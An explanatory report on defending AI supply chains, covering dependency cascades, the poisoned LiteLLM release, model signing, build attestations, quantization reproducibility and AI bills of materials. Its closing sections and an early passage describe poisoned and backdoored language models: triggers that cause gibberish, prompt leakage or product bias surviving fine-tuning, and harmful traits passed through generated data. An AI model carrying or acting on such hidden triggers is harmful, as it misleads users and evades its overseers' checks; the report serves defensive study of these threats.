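# Layered defences for AI supply chains: provenance, version pinning, redundancy and fallback

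## What AI systems depend on and how one fault spreads

An AI system's supply chain consists of the parts it needs that other people make, including trained models, the data used to develop them, software packages and computing services. Most organisations that use AI do not build all these parts themselves. They download one model, pay for access to another over the internet, and connect the two with publicly available packages from companies and volunteers. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, groups the parts into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

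An upstream component is a part that someone else supplies, and the system that uses it is downstream. An artifact is a file or set of files that people distribute and load, such as a software package or a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Registries are public stores of artifacts. PyPI holds Python packages, npm holds JavaScript packages, and Hugging Face holds models and datasets. Layered defence means putting several different protections between upstream components and the people who rely on the finished system, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail.

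### A document assistant and its dependencies

Take a company whose staff put questions about its contracts and manuals to a document assistant. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores the results. When an employee types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, the database returns the nearest passages, and the assistant joins question and passages into one prompt. A gateway then sends the prompt to a large language model, which writes the answer. (A gateway is software that passes an application's requests to one of several model suppliers and holds the access keys for each.)

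The company downloaded the embedding model from Hugging Face and runs it on its own machines. The language model is hosted, meaning that it runs on a supplier's computers. The company reaches it through an API, an interface for programs, and never holds the weights. About a hundred Python packages connect the parts of the system.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats the embedding model, the database, the retrieval step and the assembly of the prompt as separate points of attack. For instance, a poisoned embedding model could fetch harmful passages for particular questions, and a compromised vector database could leak one customer's documents to another.

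The company's developers chose perhaps a dozen packages, the direct dependencies, and those needed others, which in turn needed more. Arafat (2025), whose measurements appear in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), studied ten package ecosystems and found that a declared dependency brings in a median of eight to ten indirect ones. A dozen direct dependencies therefore become roughly a hundred packages, or somewhat fewer once duplicates are removed. *PyPitfall* (2025), a survey of 378,573 PyPI packages, reports an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies per package, though it counts a package once for each path that leads to it. The longest chains are 23 levels deep.

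Larger systems have far more dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, spanning data collection to serving. Those projects declare 4,664 packages and pull in 11,508 once a package manager has followed every dependency. Indirect dependencies add nearly four lines of code for each line in the projects themselves. The 48 projects are a hand-picked sample of heavy infrastructure, so the totals indicate scale but do not estimate the dependencies of a typical application.

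Package managers at least record these links, but other links are not listed anywhere. For example, the assistant's stored vectors work only with the embedding model that produced them. If an engineer updates that model and forgets to rebuild the database, the assistant will compare new vectors with old ones, fetch poorly matched passages, and answer without crashing. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same kind of unwritten coupling between a prompt and the output format that the rest of the program requires from the model. They point out that traditional software tends to fail with an error message when two parts do not fit, while AI systems tend to go on giving plausible results.

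### Checking a file, and renting a model that has no file

Because the company holds the embedding model's weights, it can check them, usually with a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. The company records the hash of the copy it tested, and its servers recompute the hash before they load the model. If the two hashes differ, the file is not the one the company tested, and the servers should refuse it.

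If the expected hash came from the same web page as the file, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. NCSC New Zealand warns in its advice on datasets that hashes and signatures check integrity only against the source and do not cover changes made before publication.

A digital signature adds an identity to a file's hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Anyone who steals the private key can sign files too, and intruders may not need to steal it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a hijacked build system can put malicious code into a package and still produce a valid signature, because the legitimate system did produce the file. These weaknesses explain the interest in provenance, a record of who made an artifact, from what, and by what process. In *Securing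 the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain that a list of ingredients covers what is in an artifact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made.

None of this works on the hosted language model, because the company only sends and receives text and has no file to fingerprint. The supplier can replace the model without changing its address, and the company can then restore its own earlier prompts and code but not the earlier model. Renting also has advantages, because the supplier does the patching and no model file that could contain hostile code runs on the company's machines. With downloaded weights, the company can keep a copy indefinitely but must find and repair faults itself.

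### Four kinds of failure

**Malicious replacement.** On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package, on PyPI. The added code stole passwords and access keys. PyPI blocked both versions within 46 minutes, but FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 47,000 downloads in that time. FutureSearch also found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version rules loose enough to accept the poisoned releases. These packages were exposed to the attack, but projects that installed nothing during those minutes were not harmed. FutureSearch was itself infected. Its *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the infection to a mostly disused tool that listed LiteLLM without a fixed version. A code editor started the tool automatically, and the installer fetched the newest release, which was then minutes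 old.

**Unannounced change.** A supplier may change its hosted model without notice to improve it, and break something that customers had tuned to the old behaviour. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older, much-quoted measurement in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. In the document assistant, such a change might cause longer answers, more refusals, or a citation format that the next piece of code can no longer read.

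**Unavailability.** An outage at the supplier can stop the assistant for an hour. If the supplier retires the model, the assistant stops working permanently unless the company moves to a successor and retests its prompts. A downloaded model can also disappear from its registry, but a company that kept a copy can carry on using it.

Developers can introduce a security flaw into a package by accident. Log4j, a logging package for Java, had a feature that let an attacker run code on a distant machine by typing a short text into a web form. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the scale of the scramble that followed to the package's position. It was often deep in the dependency graph, as many as twelve layers down, and in some cases several intermediate packages had to update before the one at the top could. AI projects also have many flaws of this sort. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package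 Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified 388 outside packages in the code of open-source language models and collected 890 known vulnerabilities. Checking a file's hash does not guard against these flaws, because the flawed file is the one its publisher meant to release.

A protection that works well against one of these failures can be useless against another, or even make it worse.

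| Defence | Malicious replacement | Unannounced change | Unavailability | Flaw from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and build records | Expose a file altered after signing | Expose an altered file; nothing to check on a hosted model | No help | No help |
| Inventory of components and their ancestry | Finds the affected systems | Finds the affected systems | Shows what will stop | Finds the affected systems |
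| Pinning (accepting one exact version) | Keeps out later poisoned releases | Works for files; for a hosted model, only if the supplier offers fixed versions | Helps only with a stored copy | Keeps the flaw in place |
| Cooldown (waiting before installing a new release) | Gives others time to find the attack | Gives time for testing | No help | Delays the repair |
| Scanning | Catches some attacks | Little help | No help | Catches some known flaws |
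| Safe loading and isolation | Limit what hostile code can reach | No help | No help | Limit what an attacker gains from the flaw |
| Second supplier | Allows a switch after discovery | Allows a switch after discovery | Keeps the service running | Allows a switch, unless both share the flaw |
| Fallback (reduced service when a part fails) | Covers the time a part is switched off | Helps if someone notices the change | Keeps some of the service running | Covers the time until repair |
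| Contracts | Can require prompt warning | Can require notice | Can set notice periods and exit terms | Can require disclosure and repair |

Pinning and cooldowns keep out repairs as well as poisoned releases. A company that pins its hundred packages therefore needs a way to learn about new flaws and to let urgent fixes through early.

### How far flagged models have spread

A cascade is damage that spreads from one upstream component to many systems that depend on it, directly or through other components. For packages, the route is at least recorded. Models also spread by copying, when developers fine-tune a published model (train it a little further on their own data) and publish the result under a new name.

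Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured both routes. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Insights DB, a public database of scan results, had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover code that runs when someone loads the file, hidden changes to a model's structure that produce manipulated outputs when triggered, and unsafe operations during use. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name, and searched Hugging Face for fine-tuned descendants and for Spaces, the web applications it hosts.

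They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in GitHub projects, at 21,313 places in the code of 5,040 repositories. Some of those projects publish their own software, totalling 185 packages, mostly container images (bundles of an application with everything it needs to run). Only 136 flagged models had been fine-tuned, producing 419 new models. Another 1,239 Spaces referred to at least one flagged model.

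These counts can mislead. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model from Hugging Face that developers use mainly in automated tests. A better example is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative and which the paper calls distilbert-student. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories, including a workflow product that ships the code in its container images. It also appears in 82 Spaces and has 24 fine-tuned descendants. The original file format can carry executable code, and only four of the descendants have moved to a safer one. Repairing the parent would not fix the other 20, because each is a separate file that someone else owns.

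The second half of the study looked at how developers load these models. The researchers took 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, and built graphs of how the model's name passes through each program. They then used an algorithm to find the structures that recurred most often. It returned 809 patterns, which they reduced to 195 and sorted into four groups. In the simplest group, the name goes straight into a loading function. In the others, it first passes through variables or helper functions, or its use depends on a condition. The conditions concerned such things as which model to load or whether a saved copy already existed. The researchers found no provenance check, hash comparison or cleaning of the file in any of the patterns.

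They also traced 533 loading paths on which a flagged file could run its embedded code. About half (272) used functions without a built-in safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had left an available safeguard unset or turned it off. How much an unset safeguard matters depends on the default in the installed version of the library.

The absence of checks is strong evidence about common practice but weaker evidence about any single project, because an algorithm that searches for frequent patterns will miss the rare team that verifies its models. A company might also do its checking outside the code, for example by allowing downloads only from an internal store of approved files, which a GitHub repository would not show. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a reference in code does not prove that anyone loads the model, let alone that anyone has exploited it. They also think their counts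 are probably too low, because a text search misses names that a program assembles as it runs or reads from a settings file.

A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, which can execute code during loading. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, the database's guide to its labels, defines the more serious flag for such files as "potentially malicious code which will run when the model is loaded". Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* defines a milder flag, "suspicious", for code that "has not been conclusively determined to be malicious". Automatic scanners assign the labels, and users can dispute them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog (2025), which sells a rival scanner, reported that more than 96% of the models that pickle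 scanning had marked unsafe on the site were false alarms. JFrog examined a different set of flags, so its percentage should not be applied to the 16,977. The study behind that figure is best read as a measure of how far a bad model could spread before anything in the code stopped it. It does not establish how many of these models are bad.

### Why layers multiply, and when they do not

Because the protections at each point are so patchy, the natural response is to use several. Suppose that for every new package, the company verifies the publisher's signature, reads the build record, and confirms that the release came from the publisher's usual account. If each check misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

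Independence is a demanding condition. It requires that an attack which has already fooled the signature check be no more likely than any other attack to fool the build record. The general rule, where the upright bar means "given that", makes no such assumption:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

Suppose instead that all three checks miss the same 10% of attacks, those in which an intruder has stolen the one credential that controls the publisher's build system and account. The signature and build record are genuine, and the release comes from the right account. The second and third factors therefore rise from 0.1 to 1, and the three checks together miss 10% of attacks, as many as one check alone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate components at once.

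Even a small overlap can cause most of the combined misses. If 2% of attacks involve the stolen credential and defeat all three checks, and the remaining misses are independent, each check still misses 10% overall, but the three together miss about 2.05%. That is about twenty times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. Nearly all of the combined misses come from the shared credential, so a fourth check that trusts it would barely reduce the total. Protecting the credential, or adding a check that does not rely on it, would reduce the total much more. The same reasoning applies to a company that rents models from two suppliers who share a data centre.

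The LiteLLM attack followed this course. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, as part of their automated build. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, judged that the intruders had probably obtained LiteLLM's PyPI credentials that way and used them to publish the poisoned versions directly. A tool added as a layer of defence thus gave the attackers access, and the releases looked authentic to anyone who checked only the publisher's account on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of its official container image were unaffected because the image takes its packages from a list of fixed versions, which a stolen PyPI credential does not let an attacker edit.

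## Signatures and build records: proving where a model or package came from

A lock file records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package an application installs. During the LiteLLM attack, lock files protected projects that had already recorded an older version, but not anyone who first installed LiteLLM while the poisoned versions were available, because their lock files recorded the poisoned file's hash. A matching hash shows that the bytes have not changed, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

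Signatures and build records are meant to show where a model or package came from. A signature binds its files to an identity, and a build record to the process that made them.

### Signing a model step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the main standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A model is usually a folder of several files, and the standard covers the folder as a unit. Suppose the publisher of the document assistant's embedding model wants to sign it:

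1. A signing program computes the hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the publisher uploads beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. After downloading everything, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that the signer is the one it expected. It then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the manifest.

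Now suppose that an intruder at the registry changes a few numbers in the second weight file. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 41c0…9e | 41c0…9e |
| Tokenizer (splits text into units for the model) | b7d2…15 | b7d2…15 |
| Weights, part 1 | 0fa6…c3 | 0fa6…c3 |
| Weights, part 2 | 8e31…7a | **d95b…02** |

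The last row does not match, so verification fails. The intruder could edit the manifest to show the new hash, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. They could also sign the edited manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so only a user who had specified the expected signer would notice the substitution. Or they could delete the signature file and hope that the user's software loads unsigned models.

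Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing with a small Granite model from IBM. It signs and verifies the model's folder, then deletes the configuration file and verifies again. The second check fails with "Signature mismatch".

Signing each file separately would be less safe because, as Red Hat points out, someone could combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that nobody had released. Listing separate hashes in one signed manifest avoids this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that a computer can calculate the hashes in parallel, and that a user who needs only one of several file formats can check just those files.

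A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates (text that a program wraps around the user's message) and other auxiliary files. Signing only the weights leaves these files open to change. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use blocks the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs.

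### Sigstore and signing without a permanent key

Traditional signing requires the publisher to keep a private key safe for years and make the matching public key easy to find. Sigstore, a free public service that the OpenSSF standard supports, replaces the permanent key with a login. The publisher, or the automated job that trains the model, first proves its identity to a login provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Rekor, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, records the signature and certificate.

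The certificate will have expired if someone downloads the model a year later, but the signature still counts because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. To check the signature, the user must specify the expected identity and the login provider that confirmed it. For instance, IBM gives users of its signed Granite models a command that includes an IBM email address and IBM's login service.

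The log also lets publishers discover signatures they did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who could not release a model under the company's identity without leaving a public entry. This works only if somebody reads the log, and few people seem to. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (USENIX Security 2026), Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and heard very little about monitoring.

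Eight of the 17 interviewees praised Sigstore's ease of use, the advantage they mentioned most often. Six reported trouble with its public log. Some worried that entries would expose details of private projects, and others could not use the log on networks cut off from the internet. Six also reported slow responses or limits on the number of signatures, mostly in larger organisations. The first interviewees were people connected with the in-toto project and the KubeCon conference, and 13 of the 17 worked for organisations that already used Sigstore. The sample probably leans towards people who like the tool, so the complaints deserve more weight than the praise.

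Keyless signing removes the key that a thief could steal, but it makes the login account more valuable to attackers. Anyone who takes over the account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign with it.

### Build records and trusted publishing

A publisher's signature does not show how the publisher made the file. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts two traditions. Debian, a Linux distribution, compiles packages on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, then signs the results. Registries such as PyPI accept finished files from anyone with an account, and the author may have built them on a laptop. If such a registry signs the files, its signature shows only that a download matches the upload. A release uploaded with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a genuine one.

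Build records, usually in the form of in-toto attestations, supply some of the missing history. In-toto is an open format for signed statements about files. Each statement contains the file's hash, a label for the type of claim, and the claim itself. The hash prevents anyone from attaching the statement to a different file. (The OpenSSF manifest is itself an in-toto statement that lists the model's files.) According to the summary in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the claim in a build record covers the service that built the file, the instructions and settings it followed, and the hashes of the dependencies it used.

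SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades these records by how hard they are to forge:

- **Build Level 1** requires only that a record exists. The producer can write it, and can get it wrong or lie.
- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, so that a developer cannot simply edit it.
- **Build Level 3** requires the service to isolate each build from others and to keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. A malicious build script then cannot forge its own record.

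Even at Level 3, the service will accurately record a build of malicious source code and sign the output of a build in which a poisoned dependency has run. In 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid build records.

With trusted publishing, a project's owner tells the registry which source repository and which workflow (the automated script that builds and publishes the package) may release new versions. When the workflow runs, the service that hosts it issues a short-lived token identifying the repository and workflow. The registry checks this token before accepting the upload. Some registries also keep a publish attestation, which records the workflow that uploaded each file. Developers no longer need to store a permanent upload credential. However, Nesbitt warns that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious release, because the workflow's identity is now the credential.

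This would probably have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because the build would have held no permanent credential for the intruders to steal and use later. But the compromised scanner was already running inside the build, so if that workflow had permission to publish, the intruders might still have released the same files through it.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
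|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | The file is the one someone recorded earlier | Whether it was the right file then |
| Registry's signature | The download matches the upload | Whether the uploader was the real publisher |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files | Whether a thief was using it, and how the files were made |
| Publish attestation | A particular workflow uploaded the file | Whether someone had hijacked the workflow |
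| SLSA build record | A particular service built the file from a particular version of the source | Whether the source and its dependencies are honest |

None of these checks shows that the code is harmless or that the model behaves well. A publisher who trains a hidden behaviour into a model can still sign it correctly and produce an accurate build record. CoSAI proposes extending signatures to claims about properties, such as a model's score on a test. The signature would prove who reported the score, but the score could still be false. CoSAI expects users who catch a signer in a false claim to trust that signer less. This gives publishers a reason to be honest but does not protect the first users who rely on a false claim.

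### Which signatures to accept, and when to refuse

Model signing protects users from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they verify the signature against the right identity and refuse the model when the check fails. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is true only for those users. They need a written policy that software can enforce.

For a package with a build record, the policy should specify the source repository and workflow as well as the build service. Otherwise an attacker could copy the project into their own repository, add malicious code, build it on the same service, and obtain a genuine record.

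Model policies also need more than the signer's identity. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of computers. KServe usually has a helper program download the model after the cluster finishes its security checks, so those checks don't cover the weights. Kliukovkin has proposed that the helper verify the weights, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the design when the paper appeared.

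The proposal requires the policy to include the model's name and, where possible, its version. A policy with only the signer's identity would accept anything the signer had ever signed, so an intruder who controlled the storage could substitute an old release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same company. Kliukovkin leaves open how the helper should check whether a correctly signed version is still current.

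The helper must also fail closed, meaning that it refuses to start the model whenever verification does not succeed, including when the signature file is missing, the certificate service is unreachable or the verifier itself crashes. If a missing signature produced only a warning, an intruder could defeat the system by deleting one file. Kliukovkin allows a warning mode while operators introduce the check, but says that it gives no protection. However, failing closed lets the same intruder prevent the service from starting. Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off, and an operator can limit the disruption by keeping a verified copy of the model elsewhere.

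Verification can add little time to a download if the hash is computed as the data arrives. Kliukovkin timed downloads of 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that this method added less than 0.1% to the download time. Computing the hash afterwards added 53%, because the files were too large to stay in memory and the machine had to read them back from disk. The tests used one machine and did not time the signature check, which involves contacting Sigstore if the publisher used keyless signing.

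CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before a program loads it, because someone could change the files after an earlier check. The KServe design checks once, at startup, and trusts the other programs that share the model's storage.

### The copies people run are often not the ones the publisher signed

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization rewrites the weight files, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. A third party usually does the conversion and could sign the result, but that signature would identify the converter without showing that the new file was made faithfully from the signed original.

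Someone else can establish this by repeating the conversion and comparing the bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, in August 2026. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded all the inputs needed to repeat the conversion, although the original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and other build settings.

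The researchers then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only the publisher's description. On ordinary PC processors, they matched seven after adding the precision the publisher had chosen for each group of weights and a compiler setting that controls rounding. The setting determines whether the processor rounds after a multiplication and again after an addition, or only once after both. The difference is tiny, but when two possible scales for a block of weights are nearly tied, it can change which one the converter chooses and therefore which numbers it stores. The researchers never reproduced the eighth file, which came from an older version of the conversion software.

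Without these details, a mismatch could come from either tampering or an honest converter with a different compiler. Liu and Tsai also tested statistical methods for telling the two apart. These could miss random changes affecting up to about 0.2% of the weights, and they missed a targeted edit entirely. Fixing the compiler setting works better. In a direct comparison of four quantized formats, it made the results identical on both types of processor they tested. In the one model and format they checked for quality, prediction error rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

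The remedy therefore seems to take little effort, and publishers of quantized models could adopt it now. But it would not expose weights that a malicious publisher designed to misbehave after quantization, because a correct conversion of those weights would produce exactly the same quantized model.

### Who signs models and code

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. It reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. Users can look for a "Signed" label and verify the files with OpenSSF's tool. NVIDIA instructs them to fetch its certificate from NGC, which also supplies the models, so a cautious user would keep a separate, trusted copy of the certificate.

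Other publishers are at an earlier stage. IBM still labels signing for Granite "experimental". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity during upload. Uploaders would not need to learn anything new, but the signature would show only that someone with access to the account had uploaded the model.

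Hugging Face matters most for the spread of downloaded models, and no current count of its signed models seems to exist. The web page for *modelvet*, a small tool that checks downloads, calls OpenSSF signatures "essentially unadopted" there in 2026. That is its developer's impression, with no measurement behind it. The best published figure is old and concerns signed commits (recorded changes to a repository) instead of signed models. It comes from Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), who compared four registries in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. Their results for 2023 were:

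| Registry | Position on signing | Share signed | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that requiring signatures increases their number and that good tools improve their quality. News of major attacks, including the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, had no visible effect on either. The conclusion about quantity is convincing because the gap between Maven and the others is so large. The evidence on quality is thinner, since it rests mainly on Docker Hub, which had a perfect score because its tool blocked bad signatures from being uploaded. On Maven and PyPI, problems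 with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, accounted for more than 99% of the failures. Sigstore was designed to remove the burden of managing keys, though the table predates its wide use on these registries.

Developers rarely sign source code themselves either. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) examined 16.1 million commits by 71,694 developers. About 24% of the commits were signed, but 83% of those signatures came from GitHub itself, which automatically signs changes that people make through its website. Among the 61,364 developers who had committed from outside the website, only 5.94% had ever signed a commit, and 42% of those who had later stopped signing while continuing to work. About one in eight of the signatures made outside the website failed GitHub's verification, usually because the developer had not registered the key.

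GitHub's automatic signatures add little protection against a stolen account. An intruder who logs in and edits a file on the website gets the same "Verified" label as the owner. This also weakens build records, because a record can correctly identify the commit behind a package without showing that the right person wrote it. The GitHub sample includes many hobby projects, and developers of important packages may sign more often. Still, the results suggest that the share of signed models would rise quickly if model hubs signed every upload automatically. Most of those signatures would show only that the uploader had logged in to the account, not that they held a key the author controlled separately.

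There is even less evidence on how many users verify signatures. Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in the common patterns of model-loading code they studied, and Kliukovkin reports that operators who want to enforce signatures on downloaded models must still set this up by hand. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when a developer uses it to make another model. If hubs and loading software did this by default, existing signatures would protect far more people.

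### Attesting how a model was trained

A package's build record leads back to source code that people can read. A model's build record would have to cover its training data and process. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a set of training claims and tie them to the hash of the finished model. The claims would identify the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software and hardware, the main settings, and the logs of the run. A second set, for the release, would cover the file format, any embedded code, the results of security scans, and the permissions the model needs.

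An automated gate would check these claims before a model entered an organisation's systems, then allow, quarantine or block the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and uses a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model, and lists what the team must supply or change. If a test in an isolated environment then shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

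This is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet reported any tests of the gate. They plan to measure its speed, false alarms, and coverage of several kinds of attack. Their proposed coverage measure counts an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one rule. A high score would show that the gate detects many attacks, but not how many it stops.

A harder problem is that the developer supplies the training claims. A developer who used a poisoned dataset could leave it off the list and still produce a valid signature. Outsiders can sometimes detect this kind of deception in ordinary software by rebuilding the program. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of Debian's packages for one common type of processor give identical bytes when rebuilt. Most outsiders could not afford to repeat a large training run, and small differences in hardware and timing would usually produce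 different weights anyway.

Special processors that sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs could reduce the need to trust the developer. Kliukovkin cites a research system, Atlas, that applies this idea to a model's life cycle. Users would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever chose the data. Even a complete and truthful list of datasets would not show what the model had learned from them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a rare trigger, may require task-specific tests.

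## Inventories and lineage: finding every system that contains a faulty model

A correctly signed model may turn out to be faulty months after thousands of people have downloaded it. Everyone who uses that model, or one made from it, then has to find every affected system. The company with the document assistant probably knows the name of its embedding model, but it may not know that the publisher fine-tuned that model from another one, in which researchers have just found a backdoor.

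An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists software packages. The most important entry for a recall is a model's lineage, the chain of parent models and datasets that developers derived it from.

### What an AIBOM records

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard. It treats a model as a component, much like a package. An entry for the embedding model might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

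```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example-org/contract-embedder",
  "version": "3f9a1c7e…",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-org/contract-embedder@3f9a1c7e…",
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "name": "model.safetensors",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c47b…e9" }]
  }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/base-encoder",
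      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-encoder@b20d64f8…"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "contract-pairs" }] }
  }
}
```

The "purl", or package URL, gives the registry, the owner, the model's name and, after the @ sign, the commit (a saved state of the repository). Models rarely have version numbers as packages do, so OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses the commit as the version. The hash identifies the weights file, and the dataset reference points to a fuller entry elsewhere in the AIBOM.

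The "ancestors" field identifies the parent model. That parent can have its own AIBOM with its own ancestors, so a program can follow the chain upwards. The program needs the parent's commit to do this reliably, but even the official guide's example of a fine-tuned model gives its ancestor, Meta's Llama 3.2, by name only. A reader could not tell which version of the files the developer started from.

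A separate list of dependencies records that the document assistant uses this embedding model. Without this list, the company would know that it had the model but not which application loaded it. The hosted language model gets an entry too, but the company knows only what the supplier discloses about its ancestors.

SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, stores these links as separate statements, each running from one element to another. One statement can link a model to the model it descends from, and another can link it to a dataset used to train it. SPDX's AI profile also requires a statement of each model's licence.

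The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of what an AIBOM should contain, whatever its format. A model's name, version, producer and hash each have their own element, but its lineage belongs in the model's description, along with its capabilities and limitations. A general element for dependencies can also record that one component derives from another. This element is worth using because software can search a structured link far more easily than a paragraph of text.

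### What a model can inherit from its parent

Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared the weights of Nous-Hermes, a popular fine-tuned model, with those of its parent, Llama 2. Their cosine similarity was 0.9998, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A harmful behaviour in the parent may therefore survive in the child unless the new training removes it.

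Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning survives fine-tuning in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained language models from scratch with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, then fine-tuned them into chat assistants in the usual way. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the assistant produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, another made it reveal text from its prompt, and the third made it favour certain products and false claims. The fourth attack, which was meant to switch off the assistant's safety training, did not survive. A fine-tuned model is therefore likely enough to inherit a fault from its base model to justify a recall, although no particular fault is certain to carry over.

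A trait can also pass between models without anyone copying weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and used the lists to fine-tune a second copy of the original model. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed on the same way. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so an investigator would need to know which model's output a model was trained on and which base model it came from.

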